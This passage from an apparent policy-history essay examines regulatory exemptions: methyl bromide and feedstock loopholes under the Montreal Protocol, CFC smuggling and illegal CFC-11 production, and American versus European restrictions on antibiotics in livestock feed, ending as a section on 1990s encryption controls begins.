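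The inhaler exemption was easier to close than most for several reasons. Inhalers can be separated from other uses because health authorities already license them brand by brand and can count the propellant that goes into them. Few companies make them. Most importantly, some of the companies that held exemptions also owned the substitutes, so they had reason to want the exemption to end once their new products were on sale. Nearly all the new inhalers used HFC-134a, and in 2014 manufacturers worldwide put 9,400 tonnes of HFCs into about 630 million inhalers. Switching from CFCs cut the climate impact of inhalers by about 90%, but left them dependent on gases that governments agreed in 2016 to phase down.

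### Methyl bromide and the critical-use exemption

Farmers pump methyl bromide gas into soil before planting to kill fungi, insects and worms, and traders use it to fumigate stored crops and cargo. Manufacturers worldwide made about 76,000 tonnes for agriculture in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The United States was the largest user, with about 25,000 tonnes, half of which went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries.

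Methyl bromide therefore had a far narrower range of uses than CFCs, and removing it promised a large benefit, because bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine does. In the mid-1990s the treaty's scientists estimated that ending production by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other step still available. If broad use is what protects a technology, methyl bromide should have been easier to remove than CFCs.

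In 1997 governments set deadlines for phasing out methyl bromide of 2005 for rich countries and 2015 for developing ones. They also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, on looser terms than those for CFCs. A government could nominate a use if it judged that doing without methyl bromide would cause a "significant market disruption" and that the users had no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances. Strawberry growers, for example, did not have to show that their crop was necessary for health or for the functioning of society. The European Union pressed unsuccessfully for stricter wording.

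The United States asked for an exemption to use almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, 39% of what it had used in 1991, although the ban was meant to be complete by then. Member countries failed to agree on the request at their meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, where the American delegate warned that a refusal could break up the domestic coalition that supported the treaty. At a special meeting the following March, they approved 8,942 tonnes, 35% of the 1991 level. American exemptions for 2007 were still more than 5,000 tonnes, while the European Union, the next largest holder, had about 700. California strawberries were always the largest or second-largest exemption in the world. The last American exemption, a little over 200 tonnes and nearly all for strawberries, covered 2016, eleven years after the deadline.

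There is dispute over how badly growers needed methyl bromide. In 1998 the treaty's methyl bromide committee reported that alternatives existed for 95% of uses and that no crop depended on the chemical. In 2003 it reported that alternatives for strawberries and tomatoes were technically and economically viable. The American government answered with studies of particular growing regions, including work by economists at the University of California, Davis, that the California Strawberry Commission helped fund. These studies found that some growers would lose income and market share. Both sets of findings could be right, since a substitute that works well on average can still be worse on a particular hillside or soil. But the critical-use test gave more weight to the local findings, because it depended on the effects on the market and on the users in question.

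Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, blames the delay on rules that let participants put profit and politics ahead of precaution. The contrast with CFCs supports much of this. DuPont had a new product to sell when it gave up CFCs, but the companies that made methyl bromide had no plans to market an alternative, so none of them stood to profit from a ban. Some of these companies also had seats on the expert committee, where members accused one another of bad faith. Growers also faced foreign competition. By 2003 China, which used very little methyl bromide, had overtaken the United States as a supplier of frozen strawberries to Japan.

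The wording of the exemption is less convincing as an independent cause. Governments first promised an exemption for critical agricultural uses in 1995, in response to opposition from American farmers, so the loose test was partly a result of the growers' strength. In Olson's terms, the growers were strong because they were few, they grew the same crops in the same places, they already had a commission to speak for them, and each had a good deal to lose. The annual review still had some effect. The United States had to request its exemptions again each year from governments that disliked granting them, and the exemptions shrank by about 97% between 2005 and 2016.

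A separate exemption leaves quarantine and pre-shipment treatments out of the methyl bromide phase-out. These fumigations stop pests from travelling with traded goods, and importing countries often require them. Users need no nomination or review and face no limit on quantity, and they have used roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for decades. As a result, the world went on using the gas at ports long after it had nearly stopped using it in fields.

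### Developing countries: a delay and a fund

The treaty made its largest concession to poorer countries. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could meet each deadline ten years late. India and China, which expected to need far more refrigerators, still refused to join in 1987. They joined after governments meeting in London in 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes.

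The fund reduces what each user stands to lose by paying for the switch away from CFCs. A refrigerator factory in a poor country faced the same cost increase as one in a rich country, plus the price of new machinery, and had less money to pay for it. The fund's executive committee approves projects, and UN agencies, the World Bank or individual donor governments carry them out, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The environmental magazine Grist reported that around its tenth anniversary, the committee approved World Bank projects to finish the CFC phase-out early in four countries.

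The treaty also barred its members from buying controlled chemicals, and later products that contained them, from non-members, so countries that stayed out lost customers. Every country eventually joined.

The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 governments agreed to give the fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new and the rest is left over from earlier years. Most of the money will go towards replacing HCFCs and HFCs. At the same meeting the head of the secretariat said that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

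### Smuggling in the 1990s

The staggered deadlines created an opportunity for smuggling. After 1995 an American company could not legally make new CFC-12 for car air conditioners, but factories in developing countries could keep making it until 2010. Russia missed its 1996 deadline, and its plants closed only in 2000, with help from foreign donors. In the United States, scarcity and a federal tax had pushed up the price for owners of older cars. Estimates from the time put illegal imports at around 10,000 tonnes a year or more.

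E Magazine's *Ozone Layer Recovery* (2004) describes a man in Stuart, Florida, who pleaded guilty after trying to smuggle in ninety 30-pound cylinders of CFC-12 in false compartments on his 41-foot boat. The cargo was only about 1.2 tonnes, but it was easy to sell because any garage that serviced older cars could use it.

The treaty also made smuggling easier to hide. It banned production but still let people use and trade CFCs that were recycled or made before the deadline, a sensible concession to motorists. Old and new CFC-12 are the same chemical, so smugglers could label new gas as recycled, and a customs officer who opened a cylinder could not tell whether its contents were legal. The ban was easy to enforce against a handful of large chemical plants but much harder against thousands of repair shops. Breadth of use did weaken the restriction here, by increasing the number of possible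 buyers rather than through lobbying. The illegal trade faded in the United States as newer cars replaced the old ones.

### The CFC-11 emissions

A more serious breach came to light in 2018, through air measurements rather than customs checks. Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measure trace gases in air from remote sites. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen steadily for ten years, as expected when nobody is making any, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain such a large increase, so the most likely cause was new production.

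Locating the source took another year. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which catch air blowing off the Asian mainland. They reported in 2019 that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and that most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from elsewhere, because the stations could not detect emissions from most of the world.

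The buyers of the illegal CFC-11 were probably makers of insulation foam. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. Johnson Wax had dropped CFCs because shoppers could see them on a label, but people buying a building can't tell what gas is in its walls.

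China inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and emissions fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, close to their level before the increase. A companion study of the Korean and Japanese measurements found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average.

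Once scientists had published the evidence, enforcement of the treaty worked within about a year. But the breach had gone on for some five years, and the official reporting system never caught it, because countries report their own production and illegal factories don't declare theirs. The Multilateral Fund had paid China $150 million to close its CFC plants. A fund can pay a manufacturer to switch, but the manufacturer has a reason to switch back after the inspectors leave if the old chemical is still cheaper and better.

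Governments have been slow to fix the monitoring. At their November 2026 meeting they discussed new stations in regions without any, mostly in the global South, but could not agree on matters such as terms for the host countries. They also failed to agree on even voluntary measures against illegal trade. Governments already face a similar puzzle with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that arises mainly as a by-product. Measurements show more of it than countries' reports can account for.

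### The feedstock exemption

The largest remaining source of new emissions may be the use of chemicals as feedstocks, which is legal. A feedstock is a chemical that a factory uses up in making a different chemical. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, was once the main raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12. Since a feedstock should be destroyed in the process, the treaty does not count it as consumption. Countries must report the amounts they make and use, but the treaty sets no limit or end date and requires no nomination or test of substitutes.

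The exemption rested on two assumptions from the early 1990s. TEAP estimated that well-run factories would let only about 0.5% of the material escape. It also expected the volume to fall, because most of the carbon tetrachloride was used to make CFCs, which were soon to be phased out. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that both assumptions were wrong. Feedstock use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the share that escapes is now about 3.6% for most of them and 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride.

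The 3.6% comes from two methods that agree fairly well. One compares the amount of each gas that monitoring stations detect in the air with the amount that countries report producing, which gives losses of 2–4%. The other adds up losses of 2.5% in making the chemical, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% in turning it into the final product. The errors in volume and leak rate also multiply, so a volume 2.6 times as large, leaking at about seven times the expected rate, gives roughly nineteen times the emissions that the old assumption implied for 2000. This figure is rough because the mix of chemicals has changed.

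Much of the growth comes from the ozone treaty's own success. Factories need carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), the gases that are replacing HFCs under the Kigali amendment. In Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected*, Luke Western, one of the study's co-authors, compares this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels. Other feedstocks are used to make non-stick coatings, insecticides and medicines. One of them, HCFC-142b, is used to make a plastic for electric car batteries, and Reimann and colleagues expect its production to grow by 6% a year until 2034.

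Reimann and colleagues used an atmospheric model to compare what this means for the ozone layer under three future scenarios. For each, they estimated when the combined chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would return to its 1980 level, the usual benchmark for recovery.

| Feedstock emissions from 2024 | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|
| None | 2065 |
| 0.5% of production, as first assumed | 2066 |
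| Current rates (about 3.6%) | 2073 |

At current rates, the delay is therefore about seven years, with a range of 6 to 11. If feedstock use kept growing until 2050 as fast as it has in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. Under the original assumption, the exemption would have caused a delay of about one year, so leaving feedstocks out was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The mistake was to write an exemption that nobody had to renew, so no one had to recheck the assumptions when the evidence changed.

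The official projection for the same benchmark also slipped, from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in a 2022 one. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study that links the delay to feedstocks, leaks from old equipment, unexpected emissions and changes in the models.

The loophole could be closed without a ban. The difference between the 2066 and 2073 dates depends on leakage, so tighter valves and better handling could recover most of the lost time while factories went on making the same products. Feedstock users are also fairly easy to find, since they are large chemical plants that already report to governments. But the exemption now has more defenders than in 1990, because makers of refrigerants, plastics, batteries and drugs have built their processes around it. The exemption also makes cheating easier to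 hide, because illegal CFC-11 production requires carbon tetrachloride, and plenty of it circulates legally as feedstock.

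## Antibiotics in farm animals: the United States and Europe

An exemption can hide a forbidden practice when both involve the same product, as the legal trade in carbon tetrachloride helped hide illegal CFC-11. This problem is worse with farm antibiotics. American and European regulators no longer let farmers feed pigs medically important antibiotics just to make them grow faster, but American regulators still let farmers put the same drugs in the same feed to prevent disease.

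Antibiotics in feed were harder to restrict than CFCs in the United States, although they serve a single industry and should have been easier to restrict under the many-opponents prediction. In 1977, ten years before the Montreal Protocol, the FDA proposed to end most low-dose feeding of penicillin and tetracyclines, but drug companies did not finish removing growth-promotion claims from their labels until 2017. Sweden banned the use of antibiotics for growth promotion in 1986, and the European Union completed its own ban in 2006.

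### Four uses of the same drugs

Farmers give animals antibiotics for four purposes. Treatment means dosing sick animals. Disease control means dosing a whole group after some of its members fall ill, to stop the infection from spreading. Prevention means dosing healthy animals when illness is likely, for example in the weeks after piglets are weaned. Growth promotion means dosing animals to make them grow faster, not to target a disease.

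Treatment and control help the animal as well as its owner. Prevention is most valuable to farms that keep many animals close together, because one infection can spread through a whole barn. Growth promotion lets animals gain the same weight on less feed. The saving per animal is small, and because competing farms can all get it, some of it probably reaches shoppers as cheaper meat. Drug companies profit from every use, but they sell far more when farmers dose whole healthy herds. In 2015, products whose approved uses included growth promotion made up 71% by weight of American sales of "medically important" antibiotics, the FDA's term for drug families that also matter in human medicine.

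The four uses overlap. Low doses promote growth and also suppress infections too mild for a farmer to notice, while larger doses of the same drug treat disease, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Economic Effects of a Prohibition on the Use of Selected Animal Drugs* (1978). Some of the extra growth may come from suppressing those infections. Most antibiotics in American feed are approved for several purposes, so a purchase of medicated feed does not show why the farmer bought it, as the FDA pointed out in its *2020 Summary Report On Antimicrobials Sold or Distributed* (2021).

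### How farm use breeds resistance

In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry genes that let them survive a particular drug. The drug kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply. Feeding thousands of animals low doses for weeks prolongs this advantage. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to each other, even between species, on small loops of DNA called plasmids, so a harmless gut microbe in a pig can make a disease-causing one resistant. Resistant bacteria reach people through meat, manure, water and farm workers.

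In 1976 the microbiologist Stuart Levy and colleagues published an experiment, funded by the drug manufacturers' trade association, in which they gave chickens on a farm near Boston feed containing tetracycline. Within a week, nearly all the birds' gut bacteria were resistant to it. Resistance rose more slowly in the people on the farm. Within five to six months, 31% of their weekly samples had more than 80% resistant gut bacteria, compared with 7% of samples from neighbours.

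Levy's team had shown that feeding antibiotics to animals could change the bacteria in people nearby, but not how often this makes anyone ill. That is much harder to measure, because a patient with a resistant infection rarely knows where it came from. American officials and the farm industry argued about this question for the next forty years.

### The FDA's proposals of 1977

The debate began in Britain, where a government committee led by Michael Swann recommended in 1969 that farmers stop using medically valuable antibiotics to promote growth. The FDA set up a task force the following year. In 1973 the agency told manufacturers it would move to cancel approvals for low-dose use in feed unless they supplied data that settled its doubts about safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *Withdrawal of Notices of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2011) recounts what followed.

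An expert subcommittee that reviewed the data advised the FDA to end all low-dose feeding of penicillin immediately. It also advised the FDA to stop the use of tetracyclines for growth promotion wherever farmers had an effective substitute, but to keep allowing them for disease control where farmers had none. The subcommittee's parent committee accepted the advice on penicillin but wanted no change in the permitted uses of tetracyclines. The FDA sided with the subcommittee.

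On 30 August 1977 the agency proposed to withdraw approval for all penicillin in feed. On 21 October it proposed the same for low-dose tetracyclines, except for a few uses that had no safe and effective substitute, such as controlling fowl cholera in chickens and reducing abortions in breeding sheep. The ozone treaty later applied a similar test to essential uses. Another of the 1977 exceptions would have let ranchers give beef cattle a tetracycline to maintain weight gain during respiratory disease, so the plan would still have allowed a growth claim tied to disease.

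Opposition had begun long before the proposals. *Inside an Early Attempt to Restrict Antibiotic Use on Farms* (Schwartz, 2014) describes a 1970 lecture at a USDA research centre in which the microbiologist Stanley Falkow called for limits on antibiotics in livestock. Afterwards, someone took him aside and warned him that he was "dabbling with price of pork". Falkow later joined the FDA's subcommittee and advised Donald Kennedy, the biologist who became FDA commissioner in 1977.

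Doctors and scientists welcomed Kennedy's proposals. Farmers and the makers of animal drugs said the scientific evidence was unclear and the changes would be financially ruinous. They turned to Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi Democrat who had long chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the FDA's budget. He threatened to cut it if the agency went ahead. Kennedy consulted his superior, cabinet secretary Joseph Califano, who feared Whitten would carry out the threat and cut other parts of the agency too. Kennedy shelved the plan. Congress then directed the FDA to wait for more research, and the agency never held the hearings it had offered the drug companies.

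The industry therefore needed the support of one legislator with power over the FDA's whole budget, rather than a majority vote on whether farmers should feed penicillin to healthy pigs. The FDA had to weigh a single farm rule against everything else it did. Farm groups were well placed to get the legislator's support because, as Olson's theory predicts, they were already organised for other reasons.

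In an analysis for the Senate agriculture committee, USDA economists modelled a ban on the low-dose feeding of penicillin, tetracyclines and two other groups of drugs. They assumed that farmers would find no substitutes and change nothing else. In the first year, on a moderate estimate of how well the drugs worked, poultry would cost shoppers 10% more, pork about 4% more and beef 3% more. Each American would have about seven pounds less meat, but net farm income would rise by about $1.2 billion.

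A ban would raise farm income at first because people buy almost as much meat when its price rises. If a ban cut supply by 2% and the price rose by 5%, farmers as a group would take in about 3% more. The economists expected the gain to fade as farmers expanded, leaving income about 1% below its normal path by the fourth year. They called their results "merely suggestive".

Farmers still had reason to object, since no individual farmer could count on a share of the gain. The owner of a crowded barn might lose more animals than a neighbour with pasture, and the economists thought a ban could make large confined herds less viable. Drug companies also had reason to object, because higher meat prices would not have made up for their lost sales.

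### Thirty-four years of waiting

The FDA commissioned the research Congress had asked for, but nobody had set how much proof would be enough to decide the matter. In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences reported that existing data could neither prove nor disprove that farm antibiotics endangered people, and that the research needed to measure the risk "may not be possible". In 1984 the FDA paid for a study in the Seattle area, which found similar patterns of resistance in bacteria from patients and from poultry sold in shops. In 1987 it asked the Institute of Medicine for a review, which found considerable indirect evidence of a hazard but no conclusive direct evidence.

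By law, the FDA could withdraw a drug that was "not shown to be safe" without proving harm, so the burden of proof fell on the manufacturer. But the manufacturer had a right to a formal hearing, and hearings were slow. In 2000 the agency moved to stop poultry farmers using enrofloxacin, a relative of the human drug ciprofloxacin. Bayer, which made enrofloxacin, fought the decision, and the withdrawal took almost five years.

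In May 2011 environmental and consumer groups sued the FDA to make it act on its 1977 proposals. That December the agency withdrew them. It said that it would have to update the proposals before using them, that it had to set priorities among drugs, and that cooperation with industry would reach the same goal sooner and at less expense. It added that it was still concerned about resistance and might return to compulsory withdrawals if cooperation failed. A federal judge ordered the agency to resume the proceedings in 2012, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2014.

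### Guidance 213 and the sales figures

The FDA set out its new approach in Guidance for Industry 213, issued in December 2013. It asked manufacturers to remove growth promotion from the approved uses of medically important antibiotics within three years. It also asked them to stop selling those drugs over the counter for use in feed and water, so that farmers would need a veterinarian's order. All 26 manufacturers had agreed by autumn 2014, according to Schwartz, and the change was complete in January 2017.

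Companies could refuse to remove the growth claim from a drug's label, but once they removed it, no farmer could legally feed the drug for growth. American law lets veterinarians prescribe many animal drugs for purposes not on the label, but not drugs given in feed.

Two features of the guidance probably explain why every company complied. It covered only medically important drugs, so farmers could still use others for growth, including the ionophores that many feed to cattle. Most of the affected products were also approved for use against disease, so companies could remove the growth claim from the label and keep selling them.

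The FDA publishes the weight of antibiotics that companies sell for food animals each year. The figures below cover the medically important ones. The 2015 to 2021 figures come from an FDA report that Wilson (2023) attached to a state survey, *The Use in Maryland of Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs*. The 2022 total comes from Public News Service (2024). The FDA totals for 2023 and 2024 come from *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026), by the Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organization.

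| Year | Sales (million kg) | Change on previous year | Compared with 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.70 | | |
| 2016 | 8.36 | −14% | −14% |
| 2017 | 5.56 | −33% | −43% |
| 2018 | 6.03 | +9% | −38% |
| 2019 | 6.19 | +3% | −36% |
| 2020 | 6.00 | −3% | −38% |
| 2021 | 5.99 | 0% | −38% |
| 2022 | 6.25 | +4% | −36% |
| 2023 | 6.13 | −2% | −37% |
| 2024 | 7.10 | +16% | −27% |

CIDRAP News' *New FDA report shows more antibiotics being sold for food animals* notes that the whole decline came in 2016 and 2017. The 2017 drop is too large and too well timed to be a coincidence, so the label change clearly reduced sales. But sales have risen 28% since then.

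The sales figures cannot show that growth promotion stopped. In 2016 farmers bought 5.8 million kg of products whose labels allowed it. In 2017 that category fell to zero, while sales of products labeled only for disease rose from 2.6 million to 5.6 million kg. If sales of the products that had always been only for disease stayed the same, then about half the weight once sold with a growth claim was still sold without one. Some of that was probably used for disease all along, but nobody knows how much.

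### What the preventive exemption allows

Prevention matters so much to these figures because it resembles growth promotion in almost every practical way. The animals are healthy, the whole herd eats the drug, and the farmer gets any extra growth regardless of the reason the veterinarian writes on the order. Preventive doses are also often higher than growth doses, so a farmer who changes the stated reason from growth to prevention may end up using more of the drug.

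The rules do not limit duration either. The FDA (2026) counted more than 100 medically important feed drugs whose labels set no maximum duration for at least one approved use. In February it finalised advice on how companies could add limits, again voluntarily, and it expects the changes to take about three years. In June a coalition of 65 health, environmental, consumer and animal welfare groups petitioned the agency to withdraw approval for feeding such drugs to animals without a diagnosed illness, according to CIDRAP News' *Petition urges FDA to end routine antibiotic use on farms*. The uses they want withdrawn include "maintenance of growth", much the same claim that the FDA exempted for beef cattle in 1977.

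Better data could settle how farmers use the exemption, but the United States has no national system for collecting it. Sales are a poor substitute because, as the FDA warns in its *Questions and Answers*, farmers may store drugs or never use them. Maryland passed a law requiring reports from large farms' veterinarians. Its agriculture department contacted 1,067 veterinarians at least five times each, and seven sent data, Wilson reported. Many of the others probably treat no large herds, but seven reports are too few to show how farms across the state use antibiotics.

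The missing data make the 2024 rise hard to explain. The FDA mentions outbreaks of a respiratory virus in poultry and of bird flu in poultry and dairy cattle. Pork Business' *FDA Report Shows 16% Increase in Livestock Antimicrobial Sales in 2024* also points to disease and a difficult production year. Disease probably explains part of the rise, because veterinarians prescribe antibiotics for the bacterial infections that follow viral ones.

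Poultry disease cannot account for most of the increase, however. Sales for chickens rose by 79%, but from a low base, and this rise made up only about an eighth of the extra million kilograms. Sales for pigs rose by 13%, and pigs and cattle together took 84% of total sales. American meat production grew by less than 1%. Steven Roach of the campaign group Food Animal Concerns Trust told CIDRAP News (*US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*) that neither the industry nor the government had set reduction targets, and that farmers could still dose animals with no diagnosed infection.

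### Sweden and Denmark

Swedish farmers themselves asked for a ban on using antibiotics to promote growth. Press criticism of antibiotics in meat had worried shoppers in the early 1980s, and the Federation of Swedish Farmers decided that losing public trust would hurt its members more than losing the drugs. The government's ban took effect in January 1986.

Sweden's ban caused few problems in chickens and older pigs, but more newly weaned piglets had diarrhoea, more died, and the survivors took several days longer to reach 25 kg. Many farmers responded by getting veterinarians to prescribe antibiotics in feed at full treatment doses, so for a few years prescribed use replaced some of the banned use. Antibiotic use then fell as farmers weaned piglets later, gave them more space, cleaned pens between groups and fed them zinc oxide, which controls the same diarrhoea. By the late 1990s, total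 antibiotic use in Swedish animals was about 55% lower than before the ban, according to a 2001 review by the veterinary scientist Martin Wierup.

Denmark is a more useful comparison with the United States because it is a major pork exporter with large indoor herds. Its campaign against growth promoters began with avoparcin, which few people had heard of. Bacteria that resist avoparcin also resist vancomycin, which hospitals kept in reserve for infections that other drugs could not cure. Danish scientists found vancomycin-resistant bacteria in pigs and chickens, and the government banned avoparcin in 1995. It banned a second growth promoter, virginiamycin, in January 1998.

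The industry then gave up the rest itself. Cattle and chicken producers stopped using growth promoters early in 1998, pig producers stopped for animals over 35 kg that spring, and they stopped for younger pigs by the end of 1999. A panel that the World Health Organization assembled in 2002 reviewed the results:

- Total antibiotic use in animals fell by 54%, from about 206 tonnes at its peak in 1994 to 94 tonnes in 2001.
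- Veterinary prescriptions rose from roughly 60 tonnes in 1998 to more than 90 in 2001, mostly because more weaned pigs had diarrhoea. This only took prescriptions back to about their 1994 level, when growth promoters had come on top of them.
- Chickens needed slightly more feed, but the money saved on drugs roughly covered the cost.
- Raising a pig cost about €1 more, or about 1% of the total.

Resistance fell too. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues tested gut bacteria from Danish animals for several years. In one common species from chickens, the share of samples resistant to vancomycin's drug family fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, the share stayed at about 20% after the avoparcin ban. The researchers found that the pig bacteria carried the gene for vancomycin resistance alongside one for resistance to tylosin, another growth promoter, so tylosin use had preserved both. When farmers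 cut back on tylosin, the share dropped to 6%.

Denmark's long-term results were also good, although the ban was not the only reason. Aarestrup's group later calculated that antibiotic use per kilogram of pig fell by about half between 1992 and 2008, while productivity improved. In the mid-1990s, Denmark had restricted the profit that veterinarians could make from selling drugs, which removed a reason to prescribe too much. Use in pigs then rose slowly in the 2000s, and in 2010 the government introduced a "yellow card" scheme, which warns farms with unusually high use and sets a deadline for reducing it. Denmark could do this because it recorded prescriptions for each farm.

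### The European bans of 2006 and 2022

When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, it was allowed to keep its ban only until the end of 1998, which gave it a strong reason to persuade other members to follow. The EU suspended avoparcin in 1997. In December 1998 its governments banned four more growth promoters, including virginiamycin and tylosin. A 2003 law banned the remaining four from 1 January 2006. Those four had little or no role in human medicine, so Europe went further than the later American guidance, which did not cover such drugs.

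The effects of the bans varied by country. In the Netherlands, veterinarians' prescriptions nearly doubled in the decade up to 2007, replacing most of the growth promoters by weight. Dutch farmers were apparently using prescribed drugs for much the same purpose, as critics now suspect American farmers of doing. The ban on growth promotion therefore did little to reduce total Dutch use, which fell by more than half in the five years after 2007, once the government set compulsory targets and began comparing farms and veterinarians with each other.

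The EU's next law restricted preventive use. Since January 2022, farmers may not use antibiotics routinely or to make up for poor hygiene, inadequate husbandry or bad management. Veterinarians may prescribe them preventively only in exceptional cases, and only for an individual animal, when the risk of infection is very high and the consequences are likely to be severe. Feed mills may not add antibiotics to feed for prevention. Treating a whole group is still legal once a veterinarian has diagnosed disease in some of its members, if the infection is likely to spread and no good alternative exists. The law also bars farms abroad from selling meat to the EU if they use antibiotics to promote growth, which addresses European farmers' complaint about unfair competition.

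European sales of farm antibiotics were falling long before 2022. The Federation of Veterinarians of Europe's *What gets measures gets managed* puts the reduction at about 50% over the twelve years of a voluntary monitoring project. The latest official figures, in the European Medicines Agency's *European sales and use of antimicrobials for veterinary medicine* (2025), show that EU sales fell 24% between 2018 and 2024, from 118.3 to 89.6 mg per kilogram of livestock. The agency uses the animals' estimated weight at the time of treatment, which allows for changes in their number. The goal for 2030 is 59.2 mg.

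Antibiotic sales were lowest in 2022, the year the new limits took effect, and then rose two years in a row. The European Medicines Agency's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* reports that the long decline may be slowing or reversing, or that stockpiling, disease outbreaks or changes in herds may have caused a temporary rise. In 2022 the EU also withdrew the zinc oxide treatments that many pig farmers had relied on since giving up growth promoters, because zinc pollutes soil and may encourage resistance. Some of those farmers have probably gone back to antibiotics.

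The 2022 law has not ended mass medication either. Products that farmers mainly use on groups, such as powders for feed and drinking water, still made up 86% of antibiotic sales for food animals in 2024. Sales in countries under the law ranged from 1.8 mg per kilogram to 112.9, by a slightly different measure of animal weight. In Britain, now outside the EU, sales were 56% lower in 2025 than in 2014, according to FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026).

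EU countries sold about 4,400 tonnes of antibiotics for animals in 2024, compared with 7,100 tonnes in the United States, which produces somewhat more meat. The American figure excludes drugs that are not medically important, so the comparison slightly understates American use.

### The industry's case

Farmers and drug makers have argued since 1977 that restrictions would make animals ill and meat expensive in return for an unproven benefit. The Scandinavian record supports them on one point, since weaned piglets did suffer, and a farmer who cannot prevent an outbreak may have to treat a worse one. Dermot Hayes and Helen Jensen, economists at Iowa State University, studied the Danish ban in 2003 and concluded that ending the drugs had caused few problems for older pigs but serious ones for weaned pigs. They estimated that a similar ban would cost American producers about $4.50 per pig in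 the first year, several times the Danish cost.

The cost argument has weakened with time. In 2015 USDA economists found that using antibiotics for growth promotion raised productivity by only about 1–3%, probably because better hygiene, breeding and nutrition had reduced the drugs' benefit. An extra $1 or even $4.50 per pig hurts farmers with thin margins, but most of the loss disappears if every competitor pays it too. The 1977 warnings of financial ruin look exaggerated compared with what happened in Denmark.

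The Danish results show that restrictions reduce resistance in animals, but the effect on patients is much less clear. *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), by the campaign group Farm Forward, cites a federal estimate that drug-resistant bacteria and fungi cause 50,800 American deaths a year. Nobody knows how many of these deaths trace back to farms, and use of the drugs in human medicine is probably responsible for most.

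### Why Europe went further

Whitten's power over the FDA's budget is the best explanation for what happened in the late 1970s. It gave one committee chairman an effective veto, which no single politician had in the EU, where governments voted on the ban together. It explains less of what came later, because Whitten left Congress in 1995 and the agency waited another fifteen years before proposing a new policy. By then officials had put the subject in what one of Kennedy's former aides called the "too hard category", and they had good reason to leave it there because each drug required a separate legal fight.

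Precaution in EU law also mattered, though its wording mattered less than how courts and politicians applied it. EU governments banned virginiamycin in 1998 even though their own scientific advisers had concluded that it posed no immediate risk. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued, but an EU court upheld the ban in 2002. The court ruled that governments could act before the science was certain if the risk was more than hypothetical. American law also allowed the FDA to act without proof of harm, but Congress had told it to wait for more research.

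The organisation of the industry may explain the difference between the United States and Denmark better than farm structure does. Large confined herds depend more on preventive drugs, but both countries have many of them. Danish pig farmers owned most of their slaughterhouses through cooperatives and had one national body that could commit nearly all of them at once, so no farmer had to fear that a neighbour would keep using the drugs and undercut him. American pig and cattle farmers had no such body, and their associations were better suited to blocking a rule than to agreeing on one.

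No company had much to gain from a ban, either. DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, and GlaxoSmithKline could sell a new inhaler. But the main substitutes for growth promoters were cleaner barns, later weaning and more space, which gave companies no comparable product to sell. Vaccines were a partial exception, but the companies that made them often sold the antibiotics too.

Consumer pressure came earlier in Europe, where it influenced Swedish farmers in the 1980s, than in the United States, where it mainly affected chicken production. American food companies cut their use of antibiotics in response to public opposition (Held, 2026, *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024*). In 2013 hatcheries treated about 93% of American broiler chicks with antibiotics. By 2017 they treated 17%, and farmers had cut tetracycline in chicken feed by about 95%, much of it before the label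 change took effect. A few large companies own the birds, hatcheries and feed mills, so a restaurant chain such as McDonald's could change practices on thousands of farms by dealing with a handful of suppliers.

Cattle and pigs pass through several owners before slaughter, and no single buyer controls what they eat. Farm Forward calculates from FDA data that since 2016 antibiotic sales per kilogram of animal have fallen by 55% for chickens but by only 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs. Sales for turkeys, which attracted less attention from restaurants and shoppers, have risen by 14%, to the highest level on record. Buyers can also relax their demands without any change in the law. In 2024 the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, citing concerns about supply, relaxed its promise to serve only chicken raised without antibiotics, and it now excludes only antibiotics that are medically important.

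## Encryption in the 1990s: key escrow and export controls

Encryption is harder to police by use than farm antibiotics. American regulators could not tell whether a farmer fed antibiotics to prevent disease or to speed growth, but they could measure how much drug companies sold. The same encryption software can hide a bank transfer or a drug deal, and anyone can copy it for free. From 1993 the Clinton administration tried to preserve access to encrypted messages by promoting a chip that the government could unlock and by keeping older limits on exports of software it could not unlock. In January 2000 it dropped nearly all of these restrictions.

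### From spies and banks to online shops

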